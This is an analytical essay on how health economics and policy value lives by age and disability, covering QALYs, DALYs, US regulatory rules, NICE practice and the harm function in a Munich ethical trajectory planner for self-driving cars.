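Age is only one predictor of how long someone will live. Women outlive men and rich people outlive poor ones, so a program that maximised predicted life-years would put a rich woman ahead of a poor man of the same age. Most people who accept the use of age would want to exclude sex and income. They then need a reason other than the number of years saved for treating age differently.

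*Intergenerational Equity* (1997), by the health economist Alan Williams, sets out the fair innings argument that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps 70 years. On this view, a person who dies sooner has been cheated, and a person who has already passed that age has had a fair share. The argument is based on how much life someone has already had, whereas a life-year measure counts only the years still to come.

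Counting life-years and the fair innings view usually favour the same patient, which may be why people confuse them. They differ if a drug could give either ten more years to a 75-year-old or five more years to a seriously ill 35-year-old. Counting life-years favours the older patient, while fair innings favours the younger one. Fair innings also tends to favour poor people, who on average die earlier, whereas counting life-years tends to disadvantage them.

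A strict cut-off at 70 would be hard to defend, since it would treat people of 69 and 71 quite differently. Williams preferred weights that change gradually with a person's expected lifetime total of QALYs. Such weights raise the question of sex again, because men can expect fewer years than women. Aki Tsuchiya and Williams asked in *A "fair innings" between the sexes* (2005) whether the health system was treating men inequitably.

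In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, however long that turns out to be. He therefore rejected ranking people by the years they have left. On this view, a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old have equal claims to rescue.

Harris's position explains why it feels insulting to tell an old person that their life is worth a fifth of someone else's. But the position looks weak when one patient would gain 50 years and another a month, because treating their claims as equal seems to mean tossing a coin. A compromise is to count years only up to a limit, as the UK's liver score does by ignoring survival beyond five years.

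Defenders of age-based rules reply that age is unlike race or sex because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that a rule can therefore treat people differently at different ages and still treat them equally over their whole lives. This works for a rule that stays in place for a lifetime, but people who are already 80 when a government introduces it are disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited. People surveyed about driving dilemmas tend to spare the young, but public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not use age in such dilemmas.

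### How bad is the death of a newborn?

If everyone would otherwise live to 80, a plain life-year count treats a newborn's death as the greatest loss, at 80 years, compared with 70 for a death at 10 and 56 for a death at 24. The original DALY, which used age weights and discounting, scored the death at 10 highest of the three, at 37, and scored the other two equally, at 33.

Some philosophers think death is a greater harm to a young adult than to a newborn. Jeff McMahan argued in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that the harm of death depends partly on how strongly the victim is connected to the future they lose, through memories, plans and desires. A newborn has hardly any such connections, so on his account death at 20 is worse for the victim even though it takes fewer years. One objection is that the infant loses everything the 20-year-old loses, plus 20 more years. McMahan's reasoning also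 seems to imply that death is a smaller harm to an adult who makes few plans, which many people would reject.

The GBD's DALY totals leave out stillbirths, so the loss counted for a death jumps from zero just before birth to more than 80 years just after it. In 2006 Dean Jamison and colleagues proposed that the loss should instead rise gradually around birth. Medical facts don't determine the shape of that rise, so someone has to choose it. The choice matters a great deal for health budgets because so many of the people who die in poor countries are newborns.

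Estimates based on what parents pay to protect their children vary too widely to give a clear answer. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) reviews such estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) for children. Purchases and use of car seats implied $1.4 million for a child under 5, while a survey about asthma treatments implied $19.9 million for a 4-year-old.

### The senior death discount

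In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried placing a lower value on older people's lives when it assessed Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut air pollution from power plants. One version of the analysis valued each death prevented at $2.3 million for people over 70 and $3.7 million for younger people, a discount of 37%. This cut the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

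The discount mattered so much because air pollution mostly kills old people. Kniesner and Viscusi report that people over 65 made up 76% of the deaths the plan would prevent. They also criticise the discount's source, a British survey that produced a range of estimates, some not statistically significant.

Opponents of the EPA's age-adjusted analysis called it the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes a protest at which demonstrators wore stickers advertising 37% off. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) reports that by May the head of the EPA, Christie Whitman, had given in and announced, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making." The White House official in charge of regulatory review then advised all agencies to stop using age adjustments, and Congress banned spending on analyses that used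 them.

The White House published its guide to regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, that September. It told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age, but suggested that they also consider reporting the value of the life-years saved, with a higher value per year for older people. Even with that higher value, this method can implicitly bring back the discount on older people's lives. The Congressional Research Service gives an example in which a year is worth $400,000 to people with 15 years left and $200,000 to people with 40 years left. The older person's life is then valued at $6 million and the younger person's at $8 million.

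### US practice now

Most US agencies use one VSL for all ages. Circular A-4 justifies this on the ground that the effect of age on the VSL remains uncertain. Kniesner and Viscusi report estimates from workers' job choices that rise from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then fall to $9.4 million at 62. That curve follows earnings over a lifetime more closely than years remaining. Kniesner and Viscusi still support a single value in most contexts, for reasons of equity, and would count life-years mainly where a policy extends life very briefly, as with a new drug for the terminally ill.

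For its 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases, the EPA multiplied each person's remaining years by about $326,000. By this method, a death at age 20 counted as $18.6 million of damage and a death at age 80 as $2.8 million. This discount for age was much steeper than the one that caused the protests in 2003, but it attracted far less attention, perhaps because it was part of a calculation of the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

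In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the VSL for anyone under 18. One of its commissioners, Richard Trumka, welcomed this in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, calling children "the most valuable asset to our future as a nation". The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, none of them about product safety, and that the value of a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday. It also warned that a flat multiplier can look like a way of exaggerating a rule's benefits. Kniesner and Viscusi had made a similar point about a rule on window-blind cords, which failed its cost-benefit test even with children's lives counted double and would have needed them counted triple to pass.

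The instruction not to adjust for age is still in effect. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the White House rewrote the circular in 2023, then rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, so the dollar totals for some air pollution rules now give no value to preventing a death at any age. The agency considers the estimates too uncertain, though its administrator says it will still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the costs to industry are also uncertain, yet the EPA still counts them.

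### Who gets the vaccine first?

Changing the measure can reverse a decision about whom to vaccinate first. *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* ranks groups for vaccination in two ways. People aged 65 and over come first when the ranking is based on risk of death, but last when it is based on the average net economic return from vaccinating someone. Economic return differs from life-years, but both measures tend to give less weight to an old person's death.

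How harmful a flu outbreak seems can depend heavily on whether we count deaths or life-years lost. According to *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, the 2009 pandemic killed an estimated 612 people in the Netherlands, compared with 1,956 in an average flu season. The pandemic was less than a third as bad as an average season by deaths, but almost nine-tenths as bad by life-years lost (15,845 against 17,908), because its victims lost an average of 26 years each, compared with nine for victims of seasonal flu.

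Counting years of life saved instead of lives saved can change who should be vaccinated first, depending on the disease. If an 80-year-old has a fifth as many years left as a 30-year-old, vaccinating the 80-year-old saves more years of life only if it reduces their risk of death by more than five times as much. Covid easily met that condition, because the risk of dying from an infection was well over a hundred times higher at 80 than at 30. Joshua Goldstein, Thomas Cassidy and Kenneth Wachter found in 2021 that vaccinating the oldest people first would save both the most lives and the most years of life. Health officials choosing between those two measures therefore didn't have to settle what a year of life is worth at each age.

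## Do health measures count disabled people's lives for less?

Anyone who uses QALYs to choose between life-saving treatments will count some rescues for less than others. Suppose two people need the same operation, and each would live ten more years after it. One would be in full health, while the other would have a quality of life rated at 0.7 because of a lasting impairment that the operation can't change. Saving the first person gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 7, so saving seven people like the first counts the same as saving ten like the second. If the operation costs £250,000, each QALY costs £25,000 for the first person and about £35,700 for the second. A health service that paid up to £30,000 per QALY would fund the operation only for the first person.

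DALYs also count disabled people's lives for less when they are used to guide a decision, although the Global Burden of Disease tables on their own do not. The tables count a death that takes away ten years as ten lost years, whatever the person's health was. But an analyst calculating the DALYs that an operation averts has to subtract the disability the survivor goes on living with. If that disability has a weight of 0.3, the analyst subtracts 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the operation averts 7 DALYs.

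The gap grows as health gets worse. *The QALY is ableist* discusses people with quality scores below 0. A drug that only extended their lives would fail the cost-effectiveness test even if it were free, because each added year would count as a loss.

### Double jeopardy

John Harris made the best-known version of the objection in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). He argued that a person who has the bad luck to become disabled then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. He held that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing. *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, a paper on the ethics of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), notes that this lower priority clashes with the service's own belief that every life has equal value.

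Peter Singer and colleagues replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995) by asking what rule people would choose if they didn't know which patient they would be. If only one of the two patients above can have the operation, someone with an even chance of being either can expect 5 QALYs from a rule that always saves the patient who would be in full health (½ × 10). They can expect only 4.25 from a coin toss (¼ × 10 + ¼ × 7), so out of self-interest they would choose the first rule.

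The arithmetic is right, but it justifies the rule only to people who don't yet know whether they will be disabled. Someone born with cerebral palsy already knows, and is disadvantaged every time the rule applies. Defenders of age-based rules can at least point out that everyone who reaches 80 was once 20. Many people become disabled late in life, but the rule never favours a person disabled from birth.

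This may not be discrimination, because a QALY calculation uses a person's health, not whether they are disabled. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as imposing disadvantages on a group that are disproportionate to the benefits for others. By that definition, whether a choice discriminates depends partly on how many QALYs are at stake. It seems disproportionate to let one person die because rescuing another would gain three more QALYs, but not to rank a treatment that gains 0.1 QALYs below one that gains 5, whoever the patients are.

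### The trap in raising the score

If people with the impairment say that their lives are about as good as anyone's, analysts could raise the score from 0.7 to 0.9 or even 1. But the same score also sets the value of a cure, so raising it would make a cure count for less.

| Quality score with the impairment | QALYs from saving the person's life for ten years | QALYs from curing the impairment for ten years |
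|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10, so raising one column lowers the other. Peter Ubel, Jeff Richardson and José Luis Pinto Prades called this the "QALY trap" in 1999. A campaigner who convinces analysts that people with paraplegia live good lives also makes spinal research look like poor value.

The method behind the early DALY weights pushed respondents into the trap. Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord took it apart in *The Value of DALY Life* (1999). It used two versions of the person trade-off. In the first, respondents said how many blind people would have to gain an extra year of life to match an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. In the second, they said how many people would have to gain a year free of blindness to match that same extra year for the 1,000. With N₁ and N₂ as the two answers, the weights are:

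weight from the first question = 1 − 1,000/N₁

weight from the second question = 1,000/N₂

Respondents whose answers to the two questions gave different weights had to revise them until the weights matched. Someone who thinks it is just as important to save blind people as sighted people would answer 1,000 to the first question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. No number of cures in the second question is consistent with a weight of 0, so a respondent who thinks a cure is worth anything has to change the first answer and agree that a year of a blind person's life counts for less. The 1996 weight of 0.60 implies that a year of life for 1,000 healthy people is worth the same as a year of life for 2,500 blind people, or as curing about 1,667 people of blindness for a year.

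Many people believe both that a blind person has an equal claim to rescue and that curing blindness is worth a lot. The procedure treated this as a mistake to correct, which is a strange way to find out what people believe. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* put both questions to 35 American volunteers, including staff of health agencies and members of charities, and concedes that the exercise is not "morally neutral". The later surveys asked which of two people is healthier and dropped the question about saving disabled people. This ended the forced revisions, but the arithmetic in the table applies to any weight, however researchers obtain it.

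### Who knows what a disabled life is like?

In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues asked American emergency staff to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people who had such injuries said they were. Doctors' views may not have changed much since. In a survey of 714 US doctors that Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues published in 2021, 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

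Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named this gap in *The Disability Paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Nearly half of that group did not, so the figure doesn't show that disability makes no difference, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. The interviewees who reported a good quality of life attributed it to things that not everybody has, such as a sense of balance in their lives and good relationships with other people.

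Disabled people have had little say in the DALY weights. Of the 22 studies that Haagsma and colleagues reviewed, one had disabled people on its panel, alongside carers, health professionals and policymakers, and it only ranked 17 conditions, without producing weights. The choice of panel can matter a great deal. In Zimbabwe, the correlation between health professionals' rankings and those of the local population was only 0.32. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* reports that even the newer GBD weights, which draw on surveys of the public in several countries, differ significantly from those of a household survey in Cape Town.

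Researchers disagree about why disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders do. One explanation is that people adapt by learning new skills, changing their goals and coming to enjoy different things. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* reports that people born with disabilities show better adaptation than people who acquire them later. It also suggests that disabled people and outsiders aren't rating the same thing. Young wheelchair users define quality of life partly by achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which the standard questionnaires don't measure explicitly. A third possibility is that outsiders picture the first weeks after an injury and forget that most of life with paraplegia consists of ordinary activities such as meals, work and time with family.

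Sceptics doubt disabled people's ratings of their own lives, because "good" might mean good for someone in a wheelchair. Jason Riis and colleagues tested this idea in 2005 with 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people. Participants carried handheld computers that asked about their mood at random moments. The two groups' moods were about the same, though healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable. A shifting idea of "good" can't easily explain the similar moods, because the patients were reporting how they felt at the time.

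A more philosophical worry about disabled people's testimony is that people with few options learn to want less. Elizabeth Barnes answers in *The Minority Body* (2016) that nobody should dismiss the testimony on this ground without first showing that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute.

People who have experienced a condition don't always agree on how bad it is, either. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with a colostomy lower than people who still had one. There is good evidence that outsiders underestimate life with a stable impairment such as paralysis, but it doesn't carry over to every condition, because people adapt much less well to severe pain or depression. Replacing the public's scores with patients' scores also only moves a condition down the rows of the table above, so that saving the lives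 of people who have it counts for more and curing it counts for less.

### Why defenders keep quality in

A measure that counted only years of life would assign no value to cataract surgery, hip replacements or most pain relief. Disabled people need many such treatments, and they would get less care than they should if funders ignored quality of life.

Defenders also appeal to what people choose for themselves. *The QALY is ableist* sets out their argument that, because most people would give up some of their remaining lifetime for better health, it is only rational to value a year in poor health below a year in full health. That holds for one person choosing between two futures, but it doesn't follow that a person in poor health has a weaker claim to rescue than a stranger in good health. Most of the dispute is about this step.

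Ma, Neumann and colleagues, in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, looked at 11 published analyses of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In nine of them, the disabled patients gained more QALYs or the treatment was better value for them, because people in worse health have more room to improve. For example, a drug that raises a patient's quality-of-life score from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, while one that raises a healthier patient's score from 0.8 to 0.9 over the same period gains 1.

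This is useful evidence against the claim that QALYs always disadvantage disabled people. It is less relevant to Harris's case, in which the treatment saves a life but leaves the disability unchanged, because treatment for arthritis or kidney disease often acts on the cause of the disability.

Health economists' final defence of QALYs is usually that decision-makers use them as a guide and aren't bound by them. That is fair where a committee sees the figures and sometimes overrules them, but not where a program simply ranks patients by expected QALYs.

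### Three repairs and their costs

The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) gives every added year the same value, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, reports it alongside the QALY. The institute values each added year at about 0.85, roughly the population average, but the examples here use 1 to keep the sums simple.

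Health years in total (HYT), which Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures length and quality of life separately and then adds the two. Extra years of life count in full, and any improvement in quality, including during those extra years, counts as a further gain.

| Treatment | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years in full health for a non-disabled person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
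| Adds ten years and leaves quality at 0.7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten years and raises quality from 0.7 to 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Adds no years and raises quality from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both repairs close the gap between the first two rows. The evLYG does so by not counting better health during the added years, as the third row shows. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), an American advocacy group that opposes QALYs, lists this among the measure's drawbacks. It can disadvantage disabled people themselves. Suppose one drug gives a patient ten more years in severe pain, at a quality of 0.4, and another gives nine years at 0.9. The first drug scores higher on the evLYG, by 10 to 9. Many patients would prefer the second, which scores higher in QALYs, by 8.1 to 4.

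HYT handles that choice well but has an odd result. In the table, ten extra years at 0.9 score 12, while ten extra years in full health score 10. When two people end up with the same number of years, the one in worse health can score higher, because the score depends on where each person started as well as where they finished. This may be acceptable. Anyone who wants equal credit for rescue and some credit for cures has to accept something like it, since a disabled person whom doctors both save and partly cure has had two benefits. But it means that HYT doesn't measure how much health people end up with.

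Neither fix helps a person whose disability shortens their life. If an operation would give a non-disabled patient ten more years and a disabled patient six, valuing each year equally still gives the operation a score of 10 for the first patient and 6 for the second.

Severity modifiers instead give extra weight to QALYs for people who lose the most health to their condition. ISPOR's *Dealing with Disability in Health Technology Assessment (HTA)* (2022), the programme note for a panel at a health economics conference, asked how far such weights, as used in the Netherlands, would meet American legal objections to the QALY. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the NHS should pay for new medicines, multiplies QALYs by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs to their condition, or at least 85% of the QALYs that other people of their age and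 sex can expect. The multiplier rises to 1.7 for losses of at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

These multipliers can greatly increase the measured benefit of a drug that treats a disabling disease. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) uses Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that causes irreversible disability, as its test case. If a drug for a disease like that added ten years at a quality of 0.4, it would gain 4 QALYs, which the top multiplier would raise to 6.8. Other patients go without treatment as a result, because the service now prefers one QALY for this group to 1.6 QALYs for people with milder conditions.

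The modifier widens the gap between the scores of Harris's two patients from 3 to 5.1. Both will die without the operation, so both lose 100% of their expected health and get the top multiplier, which raises their scores to 17 and 11.9.

### From Oregon to Section 504

Around 1990 Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. Officials ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments and proposed to pay for the first 587. The ranking drew partly on a telephone survey in which about 1,000 residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be.

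Oregon's plan needed federal permission. In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it, saying that its quality-of-life ratings might reflect stereotypes about disability and so breach the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the ratings, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan the following March. The state still had to decide which treatments came first, but it relied less on a number that outsiders could inspect.

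Congress limited the use of cost per QALY in a clause of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, quoted in a letter to the government from the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America and its co-signatories (AAFA, 2023). A federally backed research institute may not use it as a threshold for what is cost-effective or recommended, and the health secretary may not use it as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. Both restrictions also cover any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". The word "threshold" leaves room for considering QALYs without a fixed cut-off, and the clause doesn't mention Medicaid or private insurers.

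In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency that advises the president and Congress, reported finding enough evidence of discriminatory effects "to warrant concern". According to *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans*, the council called for a moratorium on QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid decisions. When Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it added a related safeguard. According to a letter signed by the kidney patients' association AAKP, officials may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

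In May 2024, the US health department (HHS) issued the broadest rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). It updates the regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and state Medicaid programmes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), these organisations may not deny disabled people care, or give them an unequal chance of it, by using any "measure, assessment, or tool" that gives less value to extending a life because the person is disabled.

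The sentence doesn't name QALYs, and it covers only life extension, so a hospital could still use QALYs to compare two treatments for back pain. But the word "tool" seems broad enough to include software that ranks patients for a life-saving treatment by expected QALYs. Ranking them by evLYG would probably be allowed, since it counts each year of life gained the same for everyone.

### Where American rules stand in late 2026

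The Section 504 sentence on value assessment is still in place. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) amended the same regulations in May, but its purpose was to give organisations more time to make their websites and apps accessible.

A bill to go further has stalled. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) would extend the Affordable Care Act limit from Medicare to Medicaid and every other federal health programme, starting in January 2027. It would protect elderly and terminally ill people as well as disabled people. Read literally, that might also rule out a plain count of life-years, which gives less value to saving an 80-year-old than to saving a 30-year-old. The House narrowly passed an earlier version in February 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The new bill went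 to committee in June 2025, and the tracking site Congress Docket (2025) lists no action since. Unless it passes first, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January.

The argument has moved to foreign prices. From January 2027, CMS's *Global Benchmark for Efficient Drug Pricing (GLOBE) Model* (2026), a rule from the agency that runs Medicare, will tie manufacturers' rebates for certain drugs, mostly those that doctors give in clinics, to prices in 19 other countries. PIPC (2026) cites an analysis in which 18 of the 19 countries refer to QALYs, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counts 16 that rely on them directly or indirectly. The USC Schaeffer Center's *GLOBE Model Comment Letter* (2026) argues that Medicare would in effect be adopting other countries' values, and points to the federal ban on QALY thresholds.

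The argument has some merit. If a foreign agency held a drug's price down because disabled patients gained few QALYs from it, an American rebate based on that price would reflect the same judgment. But a rebate isn't a threshold for coverage, and a lower price doesn't by itself stop a disabled person from getting the drug. It could do so indirectly if companies stopped developing drugs for small groups of severely disabled patients. Drug companies would also lose money under the scheme whatever its effect on disabled people, which is a reason to check their allies' claims carefully. In its own lawsuit, the industry argues mainly that CMS lacks the legal authority for the scheme, according to *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B* (Grossi, 2026).

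The stalled bill would have made a difference here, because it expressly bars officials from waiving the QALY limit under Section 1115A, the legal power CMS is using for GLOBE.

### NICE's practice in England

England, by contrast, has kept the QALY central to its decisions. For many years NICE usually recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, as part of a medicines deal with the United States, the UK agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000.

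By those figures, the operation at the start of this section would be at the bottom of the new range for the first patient and just above the top for the second. But NICE appraises a treatment for everyone with the relevant condition rather than comparing individual patients, so a wheelchair user with cancer gets the same cancer drugs as anyone else. The objection is strongest for drugs that treat disabling conditions, where nearly every patient has a low quality score. The severity modifier reduces the effect for the worst of these conditions, and NICE's committees can also consider equality law and benefits that the QALY misses.

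Researchers published new UK values for scoring the EQ-5D questionnaire in March 2026, and Walker (2026), in *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*, expects them to inform future NICE appraisals. The new values reflect the current preferences of the general population, so disabled people's own ratings will still count only to the extent that the sample includes disabled people.

NICE's worst conflict with disability rights involved a cruder score, the Clinical Frailty Scale, which grades people from 1 to 9 largely by how much help they need. NICE's March 2020 guideline on critical care for Covid patients told doctors to begin with this scale and to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for those who scored 5 or more. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needed help with washing would have scored at least 6. After protests and a threat of legal action, NICE changed the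 guideline within a week and told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism.

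## What does a self-driving car's harm function decide without saying so?

A harm function is the part of a driving program that estimates, as a number, how badly a possible collision would hurt someone. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), published an unusually complete example in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). TUM's press release *Autonomous driving* (2023) presents their planner as the first to build in all 20 recommendations of an EU expert group on the ethics of driverless cars. The designers tried to avoid ranking one kind of injury above another, but the planner has to do so to choose a path.

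### From a possible crash to a number

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths that combine different speeds with different positions across the road. For each path, it estimates the risk to every nearby road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause.

A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to be, and the planner calculates the probability that the car will be in the same place. The risk changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value as that person's risk for the whole path.

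The harm estimate starts with how much the crash would change each road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of A relative to B, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter of the two. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 50 = 47.6 km/h and the car's by 75/1,575 × 50 = 2.4 km/h.

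An S-shaped logistic curve then converts the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from US crash records. They fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle involved. H is the probability that the crash causes a serious injury (MAIS3+).

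With made-up values of 5 for c₀, 0.1 for c₁ and 0 for c_area, the pedestrian's harm score is 0.44. If the car travels at 30 km/h instead, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the score drops to about 0.11. If the chance of a collision is 1%, the pedestrian's risk is 0.0044 at the higher speed and 0.0011 at the lower.

At a given speed, the speed-change formula gives almost the same result whichever vehicle hits the pedestrian. A 3,000 kg SUV at 50 km/h would change the pedestrian's speed by 48.8 km/h, only slightly more than the smaller car would. But an SUV's bonnet is higher, and Evans, de Moura and colleagues point out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that bonnet height affects which part of the body the vehicle strikes.

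### Who bears the risk?

The planner sorts its paths into four levels: paths the car can't physically follow, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. It chooses only from the best level that contains any paths. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the risk limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save.

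For each valid path, the planner adds up penalties for risk, travel time and discomfort, then picks the path with the lowest total. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the risk limit open because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

The cost of risk has four terms:

risk cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

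- J_B is the average risk to everyone nearby, so reducing it reduces the total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. It penalises paths that put most of the risk on one person.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. It is meant to protect the worst-off person.
- J_R removes part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

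The weights w determine how much each term matters, and equal weights are not neutral. Suppose two people face risks a and b, where a is larger. The total-risk term is (a + b)/2 and the equality term is a − b. With equal weights, their sum is 1.5a − 0.5b, so the sum, which the car minimises, falls when the safer person's risk rises. If a cyclist faces a risk of 0.01 and a passenger faces none, the sum is 0.015. If both face a risk of 0.01, it drops to 0.010, although the passenger is worse off and the cyclist is no better off.

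Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In this planner it can happen with any number of road users if the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight. Few real paths would raise some people's risk without lowering anyone else's, but the same arithmetic makes the planner accept extra total risk to spread risk more evenly.

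The worst-off term also depends on the planner's definition of harm. Because H is the probability of a serious injury, the "worst-off" person is the one most likely to be seriously injured if the car hits them. Someone with a 60% chance of a broken thigh bone would count as worse off than someone with a 50% chance of being killed.

The responsibility term gives each person a score r, from 0 to just under 1. If a pedestrian who crosses illegally has a score of 0.5, only half of their risk counts towards the total. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility for breaking traffic rules, for driving a heavy vehicle, and for having more room to avoid a crash, as a driver does when following another car. They keep r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts. They also intend that a plan should never rate better because it endangers someone held responsible. That requires dividing the responsibility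 term by the number of road users, as in the total-risk term, but the printed formula omits this.

Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs from one who is fleeing an attacker, and that a car can't always distinguish the two. Since the planner ignores age, it would presumably also assign a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road as much responsibility as an adult.

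### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

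Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, the risk to the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner significantly reduced the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because collisions hurt them more.

In the accidents that happened in the simulations, the ethical planner's advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared, and the calculated harm was similar to that under the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

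The test gives reasonable evidence that the planner can shift risk away from people outside the car. It can't show whether the harm function is right, because the researchers used the same function to calculate harm in the simulated accidents. The code is public, so others can try a different harm function. According to the project's code repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

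### One death for one broken thigh

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid "any judgment as to which physical harm is more severe", and decline to say in general whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. But they use the probability of MAIS3+ as the harm score, which counts a death the same as any serious injury, such as a broken thigh bone, and gives no weight to injuries below grade 3.

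The table compares this rule with the US Department of Transportation's fractions, under which a grade 3 injury counts as 0.105 of a death and a grade 2 injury as 0.047.

| Choice of paths | Expected harm by MAIS3+ | Expected harm by US fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a death, or 2% chance of a grade 3 injury | 0.010 or 0.020, so the car risks the death | 0.010 or 0.0021, so the car risks the injury |
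| 0.1% chance of a grade 3 injury, or a certain grade 2 injury | 0.001 or 0, so the car causes the grade 2 injury | 0.0001 or 0.047, so the car risks the grade 3 injury |

The best defence of MAIS3+ is that it works as a proxy. Faster crashes cause more deaths and more injuries of every grade, so reducing the risk of MAIS3+ usually reduces the risk of death too. That holds when a planner compares two speeds for the same kind of crash, but it can fail across different kinds of crash or different road users.

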